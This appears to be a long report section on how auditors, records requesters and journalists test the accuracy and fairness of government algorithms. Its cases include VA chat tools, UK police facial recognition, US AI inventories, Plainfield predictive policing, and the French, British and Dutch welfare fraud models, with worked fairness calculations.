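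The problem at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, began with classification. VA staff can use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined an internal application where staff share prompts, the instructions they type into the tools. It found 135 prompts, 79 of them clinical. The clinical prompts were most often for drafting notes and summarising patients' care.

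The department had classed another product that drafts clinical notes, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, so it had to be tested before deployment. The department did not class the chat tools that way. Its leaders compared them to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the output. The trade publication FedScoop quotes the inspectors as saying that leaders put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical".

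VA staff do not label notes that a chat tool has written, and the department's system for reporting medical errors and near misses had no category for AI. If a wrong summary harmed a patient, investigators might never learn that software had written it. Nobody can calculate an error rate either, because nobody knows how many notes the tools have produced. The inspectors could not establish how widely clinicians used the tools, so they relied on the number of people active in online discussion groups about AI. One group had 10,997 active users over 90 days, but that figure measures interest in AI rather than clinical use.

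The department's head of health accepted two of the three recommendations, including one to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact, and accepted the other in principle. The department has also begun work with the military's health agency on reporting AI-related incidents through the existing system. If clinicians use that system, it will collect the errors they notice, but calculating an error rate would also require a total, such as the number of times the tools were used.

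Process audits do sometimes lead agencies to start measuring how their tools perform. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined a tool that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to detect personal information in reports of cyber threats, so that staff do not share it unnecessarily. It compared the department's management of the tool with 11 recommended practices and found that the department had fully adopted four, partly adopted five and not adopted two: recording where the development data came from and assessing whether the data were reliable. The department accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and had carried them out by January 2025. A dashboard that staff check monthly now shows the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time each report takes. GAO's follow-up notes list these measures but do not give their values, so the public does not know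 the error rate.

### Police checks on face matches in Britain

Procedures matter more for accuracy when an agency relies on them to catch a system's mistakes. British police use retrospective facial recognition, in which software compares a face in an image, such as a CCTV still, with stored photographs and suggests possible matches. Officers are meant to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence before acting on it. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, a government page, records that after laboratory tests found bias in the software, the police expressed confidence that training and working practices protected the public from it. The government asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter.

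Until then, the inspectorate had pressed forces to use the technology more. According to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025), forces ran more than 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024, and the inspectorate told them to "fully exploit" such searches and to search the available databases before closing any investigation.

A November 2026 inspection of how UK police use retrospective facial recognition found weaknesses in the practices they had relied on. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of coverage in the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Users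 also searched with blurred images or images containing several faces, which made the results less reliable. The inspectors confirmed that the software still wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often than others.

This is better evidence of how the software performs in practice than most process audits provide, because the inspectors looked at what investigators did with the results as well as at the forces' policies. But it gives no rate, and "some investigators" could mean one in fifty or one in three. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police do not log their use of the software. If so, nobody could work out how many matches led to an arrest or how many of those arrests were mistakes. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, replied that the police remain committed to responsible use.

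The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has been auditing forces over the same period, mainly on whether they handle people's images lawfully. In August 2026 it reported mixed compliance among the forces it had sampled, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The most serious warning about accuracy came from Essex Police's own staff. The force had already paused live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks before the audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

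### What agencies have to publish

Auditors examine a few systems a year, while public inventories are meant to cover all of them. Each agency is supposed to list the AI it uses and answer the same questions about every entry. US law requires federal agencies to keep these inventories and publish them where practicable, and OMB requires a new edition at least once a year. Entries include basic facts such as the system's purpose and stage of development, and agencies also report on the required safeguards for high-impact uses.

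Agencies' AI inventories have grown quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 civilian agencies. It excludes the Pentagon, which GAO had covered separately. Five of the agencies had supplied complete information, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in theirs. Two had listed programs that they later decided were not AI. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tallies the combined federal list, now shows 3,611 systems, of which agencies had deployed 1,040. Across all stages of development, 285 of the systems are in law enforcement and 56 are in benefits processing.

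DHS, which includes the border and immigration forces, published its latest AI inventory in January 2026. The inventory listed 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). GAO examined the inventory the next month and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

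A complete entry can still omit how often a system makes mistakes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use an app called Mobile Fortify, which sends images of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by the border agency. In its entry, which DHS updated in June, ICE states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate those systems. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, it answered: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes found no results from this monitoring and no performance rate.

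The department's assurance deserves some caution, because its inspector general had earlier judged its monitoring of compliance with AI rules inadequate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met the Trump administration's own minimal standards. This criticism is compatible with GAO's finding, because Levinson-Waldman and Stafford were asking whether the public could judge a system's risks from its entry. OMB's 2024 rules explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, but its 2025 rules do not repeat this requirement.

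### How a label can empty an entry

Most of the safeguards apply only to systems that an agency itself classes as high-impact. DHS lists an ICE tool called ELITE, which extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants, as "presumed high-impact" but decided that it is not, because officers review and validate the leads before they decide what to do. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. The British inspection gives the objection some support, because it found that some officers did not properly check computer suggestions they were meant to review. It concerned a different tool, though, and nobody has published a comparable inspection of how ICE officers use ELITE.

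The department revised several labels when it updated the inventory. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the border agency removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased its answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status and deleted its safeguard answers too, although the device had been in operation since September 2025. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. ICE's deleted answers had all read "in-progress", so they gave the public little information about the device, but they did indicate that ICE still had to provide full answers.

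Other changes were improvements. The airport security agency reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and supplied information on the tool's safeguards. ICE gave a fuller account of a translation tool it uses in immigration interviews, including the vendor and the risks, though this also revealed that the tool had been in use for a year.

ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score" after seven years of use. Since 2019, it had used the score to rate people with immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop she guessed the score had not helped in the way ICE intended.

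### Systems that never reach the list

Some systems do not appear in the public inventory. A Lawfare article compares ICE's internal list with its public one, using records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit. FedScoop compared the FBI's public entries with a total given by the bureau's head of AI. The figures for the IRS come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Agency | Uses counted internally | Uses on, or eligible for, the public list |
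|---|---|---|
| ICE, May 2024 | About 42 | 23 |
| IRS, June 2025 | 126 | 61 |
| FBI, 2026 | 139 | Fewer than 70 |

The rules allow agencies to leave some AI uses out of their public inventories. The IRS withheld 65 because they were too sensitive or were exempt research projects, and some of the FBI's approved uses may not yet be in operation. But EconoTimes reports that auditors at DHS found 66 uses on the department's internal list that it had left off the public one without formal justification. The public cannot tell lawful omissions from careless ones, and the sensitive systems that agencies may omit include some of those with the greatest power over individuals.

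European registers have similar gaps. The Dutch government opened an algorithm register in December 2022, in which organisations describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data, risks and the role of staff in decisions. When the Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register. British departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, whose template has fields for a tool's owner, purpose, data, risks and model performance. The government made these records compulsory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 by January 2025. Police forces do not have to publish them.

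### When agencies do not cooperate

Auditors can recommend changes but usually cannot order them. GAO made 35 recommendations in its 2023 review of federal inventories, and by August 2024 it had recorded four as carried out. DHS submitted a newer inventory as evidence that it had fixed the problems, but GAO found that gaps remained.

Some agencies resist when auditors first ask for records. In September 2026 GAO published a review of how much access the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to agencies' data. Agencies gave GAO incomplete records or challenged its authority to conduct the review. GAO was examining how agencies handled data, not whether any AI system was accurate, but it would rely on the same powers to obtain a system's test results. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but the system can stay in use while the case proceeds.

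## Public-records requests and lawsuits

People without an auditor's powers can demand documents under freedom-of-information laws. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law covering its police forces and welfare offices. Requesters have to describe the records they want without having seen them.

### What to ask for

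Agencies have to search for existing records but generally don't have to create new ones, so a request should name documents that probably exist. The contract contains any performance target. Validation studies, which the vendor or agency ran before the system was used, contain the figures behind the accuracy claims. To work out precision, a requester needs the alerts and their outcomes, ideally in one file like the ShotSpotter spreadsheet that Brooklyn Defender Services obtained. Code is usually the hardest to get, though Rotterdam and Amsterdam both gave reporters the code for their welfare models.

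In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, sent the city's police a broad public-records request about predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. The request, which the NYPD (2017) reproduced in its answer to a court, covered any agreement to buy, license, test or evaluate such software. Another NYPD filing lists further items, including usage policies, communications with federal agencies and the data that the products used. The police had tried three companies' products and then built their own system, so a request for purchase contracts alone might have missed the trials.

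### Deadlines, refusals and appeals

A US federal agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, and can take another 10 in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which has 20 working days to answer. The requester can sue in federal court if the appeal fails, or as soon as the agency misses its deadline. The agency then has to justify what it withheld, usually with an itemised list, and the judge can read the documents in private. A requester who wins may recover legal fees.

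Britain also gives agencies 20 working days. After an internal review, a requester can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, which can order the agency to release the records, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. EU institutions have 15 working days to answer a request and 15 more to reconsider a refusal, after which the requester can go to the EU's General Court or the European Ombudsman. These rules cover only EU bodies, such as the border agency Frontex, while member states' own agencies fall under national laws. In France, an agency that does not answer within a month is legally treated as having refused, and the requester must go to an advisory commission before suing.

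An agency needs a legal ground to refuse a public-records request. Four such grounds cover most of what an outsider would want to know about police, welfare or military software.

| Ground | US federal law | UK law | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1: classified records | Sections 23 and 24: security bodies and national security | Public security and defence |
| Commercial secrets | Exemption 4: trade secrets and confidential commercial information | Section 43: trade secrets and harm to commercial interests | Harm to commercial interests |
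| Police methods | Exemption 7(E): techniques that lawbreakers could exploit | Section 31: harm to preventing or detecting crime | Harm to inspections and investigations |
| Refusing to confirm that records exist | "Glomar" response | "Neither confirm nor deny" | Sensitive documents can stay off the public register |

In Britain and the EU, an agency that withholds records to protect commercial interests or investigations must also consider whether the public interest in disclosure is stronger. US federal law has no such balancing test for commercial secrets, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made them easier to withhold. The case, Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. Since 1974, lower courts had generally let agencies withhold commercial information only if its release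 was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A 2016 amendment to FOIA still requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before withholding records, but lower courts have disagreed about how much this adds to the Court's test.

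A vendor that keeps its validation study private and gives it to a federal agency in confidence therefore has a good chance of preventing its release. But Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtains from outside the federal government, so it mostly doesn't protect the agency's own tests or its records of what happened after each alert. Requesters have a stronger claim to those outcome records than to the vendor's study, and the records are usually better evidence of how the system performs.

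An agency gives a Glomar response when it refuses to confirm or deny that records exist. The name comes from the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 2018 New York's highest court let the city's police give a Glomar response to two Muslim men who had asked whether officers had surveilled them. An entry in a public AI inventory makes such a response harder to defend, because a US agency generally can't refuse to confirm what it has officially acknowledged.

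### Thirty-four months in New York

The NYPD refused the Brennan Center's whole request within weeks and rejected its appeal in August 2016. The centre sued that December. The department then released some records and told the court that the case was moot because it had handed over everything the law required, about 550 pages. Its lawyers claimed that the remaining records were exempt under state law on several grounds, including that releasing them would reveal investigative techniques, endanger people or harm a vendor's competitive position. New York's public-records law still has a competitive-harm test like the one the Supreme Court later removed from the federal law.

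The police argued that criminals could use the inputs and algorithms to reproduce the forecasts and predict where officers would be. In response, the Brennan Center dropped its request for the code and asked for past inputs and outputs, and for vendors' emails with any trade secrets redacted. The narrower request was sensible because old forecasts can still be used to measure accuracy and are useless to criminals.

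In December 2017 Judge Barbara Jaffe of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ordered the police to release most of the records. The police asked the judge to reconsider and lost in July 2018. They began handing over the records in November 2018 and finished in April 2019, 34 months after the request. The centre received about 2,600 pages, roughly four-fifths of them after the department had told the court it was done.

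City purchase orders showed payments of more than $2.5 million to Palantir, a data company that sells a crime-forecasting feature. The requester suspected that the police used Palantir for forecasting, but the police disclosed in the lawsuit that they did not. The released records include contracts, notes on the three commercial trials, and maps that the in-house system produced. In 2015 the police commissioner, Bill Bratton, had called predictive policing "the wave of the future", according to The Intercept (2018). To check the forecasts' accuracy, someone would have to compare the maps with later crime reports.

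Later requests to the same department have not gone faster. In 2020, the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, asked for records of surveillance technology purchases. Queens Daily Eagle's *Secretive NYPD surveillance tech purchases made public* (2025) describes a five-year legal battle before the documents were released. In a separate 2023 lawsuit over police monitoring of social media, the Brennan Center (2025) was still asking a judge in April 2025 to make the department release information it had withheld. Lawsuits have also led to the release of federal records, including ICE's internal list of its AI uses.

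### Under half a per cent in Plainfield

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared predictions with reported crimes in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Its police had paid $20,500 for a first year of software from Geolitica, formerly called PredPol. Each day the software listed places and shifts in which it predicted a particular type of crime.

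The newsroom's reporters downloaded the forecasts in January 2021 from an unprotected server that anyone could reach through a link on the Los Angeles police website. They obtained the crime reports through records requests. They also asked 38 police departments when officers had patrolled the predicted places, because a patrol might prevent the crime and make a correct forecast look wrong. Only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth of data.

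Between February 25 and December 18, 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield. The reporters removed 129 because police vehicles had visited those places, leaving 23,631. They counted a prediction as correct if police later received a report of that type of crime in that place during the shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, or at most 0.42%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

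Neither police patrols nor unreported crime explains the software's low success rate. Officers rarely went to the predicted places, so patrols did not scare criminals away, and including their 129 visits in the analysis made no significant difference. Unreported crime matters more, since Americans report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police, but the success rate would still be below 1% if the predicted places had twice as many crimes as were reported.

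The number of predictions partly explains the result. The software made about 80 a day, and the police never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. If each crime could match only one prediction, at most about 28% of the predictions could have been right on the busiest day, and a smaller share on other days. Geolitica had warned another department, in Elgin, Illinois, that its software might not work well in places with little crime.

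The Markup measured only precision, the share of predictions that proved correct. It did not report what share of Plainfield's crimes fell inside the predicted places, or how often a random block would have matched. The software may have done better than chance and still been useless for directing patrols. The precision result is enough to contradict Geolitica's advertising, which quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted boxes and loved the results. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said he did not believe the department had used the software often, if at all. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

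### Britain's fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked about such systems under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department refused to give details. The National Audit Office confirmed in July 2022 that the department was using machine learning this way, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*.

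Parliament's spending committee then pressed the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which promised to publish its analysis of bias. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* noted in July 2024 that the department had not done so. A few months later, a freedom-of-information request produced an 11-page internal fairness analysis. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

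Both statements can be true. The model scores nearly a million requests a year, so even a tiny difference between groups is statistically significant. Whether the difference is unfair depends on its size and on whether people in the higher-scoring groups committed fraud more often. To judge that, an outsider would need the number of people the model flagged in each group and the number whom staff then found to have done something wrong.

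DWP has since published its own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which considers the statistics alongside the amount of fraud and the safeguards to judge whether the model is still a reasonable and proportionate control. Campaigners have kept asking for more information. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal documents also show disparities in several pilot tools, and that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

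The benefit to the taxpayer seems small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most £1.7 million a year, or about 0.2% of the £0.8 billion the department paid in advances in 2024–25. The department says its wider controls prevented much more fraud indirectly. It did not say what the model cost.

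### France's scoring code

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, calculates a risk score for more than 13 million households every month and uses it to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, spent many months on records requests for the source code. It published two versions in *CAF*, one used from 2010 to 2014 and the other from 2014 to 2018. The agency refused to release the code it was using at the time.

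The old code showed that the formula raised the scores of people who were poor or unemployed, although a former director of the agency had called the algorithm neutral. Working while receiving a disability benefit was among the factors with the strongest effect. The developers had trained the model to predict overpayments, which often result from honest mistakes, but the agency defended it as a tool against fraud.

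In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the welfare agency CNAF's use of a scoring algorithm, arguing that it breaks data protection and discrimination law. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more organisations had joined by January 2026. On January 15 the agency published the code of a new version, which it had started using that month. Five days later it still defended keeping the code secret in a brief to the court, according to the group's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). La Quadrature du Net then requested the code of the 2018 version, which was in use when the lawsuit began, and had received no answer when it filed its own brief.

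The new release includes an odds ratio for each variable. A ratio above 1 means a characteristic raises a household's score when everything else stays the same. The plaintiffs argue that this is direct discrimination if the law protects the characteristic. The agency replies that it needs the same facts to calculate what a household is owed. But an agency can use the fact that someone is a single parent to calculate a benefit without treating single parents as a higher risk.

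The plaintiffs also rely on the agency's own study of everyone on its books in 2024, which the agency had given to an ethics committee that includes some of the plaintiffs. The study found that people on minimum income, housing aid and several family benefits are over-represented among the 5% of households with the highest scores, compared with all households. The agency says the study is not reliable. La Quadrature du Net answers that score-based checks reached about 1.9% of households in 2021, so nearly all the checked households fall within the top 5%. The ethics committee's minutes support this, as they record that caseworkers check almost everyone in the top 1%.

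The two sides disagree less about the facts than this exchange suggests. The agency accepts that its method concentrates on poorer households by design ("par construction"), and says that random selection would put the pressure on other people. La Quadrature du Net accepts that overpayments are concentrated among people on minimum benefits, which it blames on the complicated rules for those benefits. So even a model that predicted overpayments very accurately would not settle the case. The court has to decide whether the agency may check poor people more often because their benefits are harder to calculate correctly.

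The court told the plaintiffs that written arguments would close at the end of January 2026, and the plaintiffs expected a public hearing that spring. They want the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which would probably add a year or more. In April, France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, published a report on benefit fraud. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) describes the justification for the unequal effects of such algorithms as approximate and the evaluation of their effects on claimants as deficient.

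### A Dutch scorecard that outlived its withdrawal

For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a "fraud scorecard" to decide which people on benefits to investigate. It was a spreadsheet and a short program with fixed weights, not machine learning. The score depended on factors such as a person's education level, whether they lived in a poor neighbourhood and whether they drove a taxi. No outsider had validated it. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how reporters used freedom-of-information requests over four months to obtain the scorecard and reconstruct its calculations.

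The national employment agency had withdrawn the scorecard in 2020. Internal emails suggest that officials withdrew it because it looked bad after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had wrongly pursued parents. Replies from municipalities showed that a group of five near Utrecht, and possibly others, had kept using a program called DPS-Matrix with the same scoring built in. The reporters' partners tracked down the developers, who confirmed that the calculations were identical. After reporters contacted them, four municipalities said they would stop using the program.

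Reporters requested documents from municipalities, compared the formulas, and found that the "fraudescorekaart" (fraud scorecard) was still in use under another name. No national register or audit had caught this. Anyone who checked only for the old name would have concluded that municipalities had stopped using the scorecard.

### Old records from a few willing agencies

Records can disprove specific statements, such as a department's assurance that it has released everything or an agency's belief that a tool is no longer in use, but they are less useful for showing how systems work now. The Plainfield predictions were five years old when The Markup published its findings, and Geolitica was about to close. The French group had to make its case about a current model using code that the agency had replaced in 2018.

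Much of what agencies release is also incomplete. New York's police blacked out most of the text in the vendor emails they first released to the Brennan Center. A requester who receives a redacted validation study can't tell whether the hidden results are good or bad.

The agencies that release records are unlikely to be typical. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for welfare models, and only Rotterdam handed over everything needed to run one, after nearly two years. Rotterdam had suspended its model by then, Plainfield had dropped its software, and the first French code released was obsolete. The public evidence will contain too many failures if agencies are more willing to release records of systems they have abandoned, but too few if agencies with embarrassing results refuse more often. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so an average of the published success rates would not be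 a fair estimate for government systems in general.

The people who request records are not typical. For example, Quinn Emanuel, a large commercial law firm, argued the Brennan Center's case. In France, where the rules on automated decisions are fairly extensive, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025) finds that court challenges are surprisingly rare.

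## Independent analysis of the model, code and data

The materials an agency hands over determine what an outsider can test. An outsider can't tell how often a system is right from its complete source code alone, or why it goes wrong from a full list of outcomes.

### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can test | What stays unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
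| Outputs only | How often the system flags each group or place | Accuracy, unless outcomes are available elsewhere | Plainfield's crime predictions |
| Totals calculated by the agency | Any rate the auditor thinks to ask for | Whether the agency calculated it correctly | Amsterdam |
| Source code | Which inputs the developers chose and how they trained and tested the system | How it scores people, unless the code contains the weights | France's older formulas |
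| Model file | The score of any real or invented person | Whether the score is right | Rotterdam |
| Individual records with outcomes | Error rates, and sometimes how a different rule would have done | Why the system chose these cases, if the model is secret | Sweden, US tax audits |

Agencies differ in which materials they release. Rotterdam gave reporters its model but no data on outcomes, while reporters in Sweden obtained outcomes but not the model.

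### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam ranked about 30,000 people on welfare with a machine-learning model it built with the consultancy Accenture. The city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores each year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. It consisted of 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the ones before it.

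Reporters sent more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam shared its code, and later the model file when the city faced possible court action. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts summarising each variable instead. But the source code of the web page with the charts contained real rows of training data, without names or postcodes. The city later confirmed the mistake and asked the reporters to delete the data.

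Because Lighthouse Reports had the model and the data, it could change one fact about everyone and see how the scores changed. To test the effect of gender, the reporters scored two otherwise identical copies of the data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. When the reporters changed all the language variables together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be placed in that group as people with good Dutch.

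The reporters also compared the real groups without changing any data, and the two tests sometimes gave quite different results. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other facts that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a long relationship. Combining traits had a larger effect, and the model flagged more than five times as many people when everyone in the data was changed into a migrant mother as when everyone was changed into a single Dutch man.

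This method can create implausible people, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial data that followed the city's consistency rules and got mostly similar results.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Lighthouse Reports showed outside experts the model's ROC curve, a graph that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Random selection gives a diagonal line, and the model's curve ran only slightly above it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, called the model "essentially random guessing".

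That is a little harsh if the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find something. Rotterdam's random checks found irregularities in about 21% of cases, so a model that did 50% better would find them in about 32%, or 320 of every 1,000 people investigated rather than 210. The city would benefit somewhat, but the other 680 people would face an investigation, possibly with a home visit, that found no irregularities.

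The training data help explain the weak result. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative set would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, so the model had learned to rate young people as higher risk from very few examples.

The reporters never received the labels showing who had broken a rule. They could show what the model penalised, including that it scored women higher, but without the labels they could not tell whether women made more mistakes or whether any of the penalties were justified.

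Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias. Its code included an unused script to test for over-representation by gender, age, district and relationship status. The city said its internal assessments had found bias it could not remove, and that it had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

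### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these faults. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, ran bias tests and dropped variables after welfare recipients objected to them. The final model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

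The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold for a flag at 0.56. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a problem more often, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before they deploy a system. Both the caseworkers and the model were biased, in opposite directions.

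| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men, people without Dutch citizenship, people with a non-Western nationality |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Little difference by nationality, but a wider gap for parents |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background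 and suspicion, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's entry in the national register. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the share of flags that deserved investigation barely changed. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people of other nationalities.

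The model probably flagged too many people because its training data contained far too many cases worth investigating, which made the threshold too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has a good explanation for the reversal, and some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would mean about 26 extra wrong flags. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in thirteen. If the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of people, the evidence of a real difference would be even weaker.

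Comparing the model with caseworkers on the same applications would have helped, but accounts differ on whether the city did this. According to Pulitzer Center's story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, saying an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, who were also biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis.

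The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can judge which applications to investigate "better than a staff member". The city made that claim before the pilot, and the entry gives none of the pilot's results.

### Two fairness measures that disagree

Whether the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on which error rate one compares. Lighthouse Reports published several rates for each group, from which one can calculate the full table of correct and incorrect predictions (the confusion matrix) per 1,000 applicants.

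| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| Nothing wrong, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Nothing wrong, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

Among people with nothing wrong, the model flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch applicants (177 out of 403) and 25.86% of Dutch applicants (137 out of 530). Non-Dutch people fared much worse by this measure, the false positive rate. But among the people the model flagged, 39.60% of the Dutch had nothing wrong, compared with 33.33% of the non-Dutch, so a flag was less reliable for Dutch people and they fared worse by that measure.

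The two disagree because the base rates differ. In these data, 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, and 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. If b is the base rate, r the recall and d the share of flags that are wrong, the false positive rate f is

f = b/(1 − b) × d/(1 − d) × r

If the city had adjusted the model until both groups had the same recall (50%) and the same share of flags that were wrong (36%), the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. To equalise that rate as well, the city would have had to let the model miss more true cases in one group.

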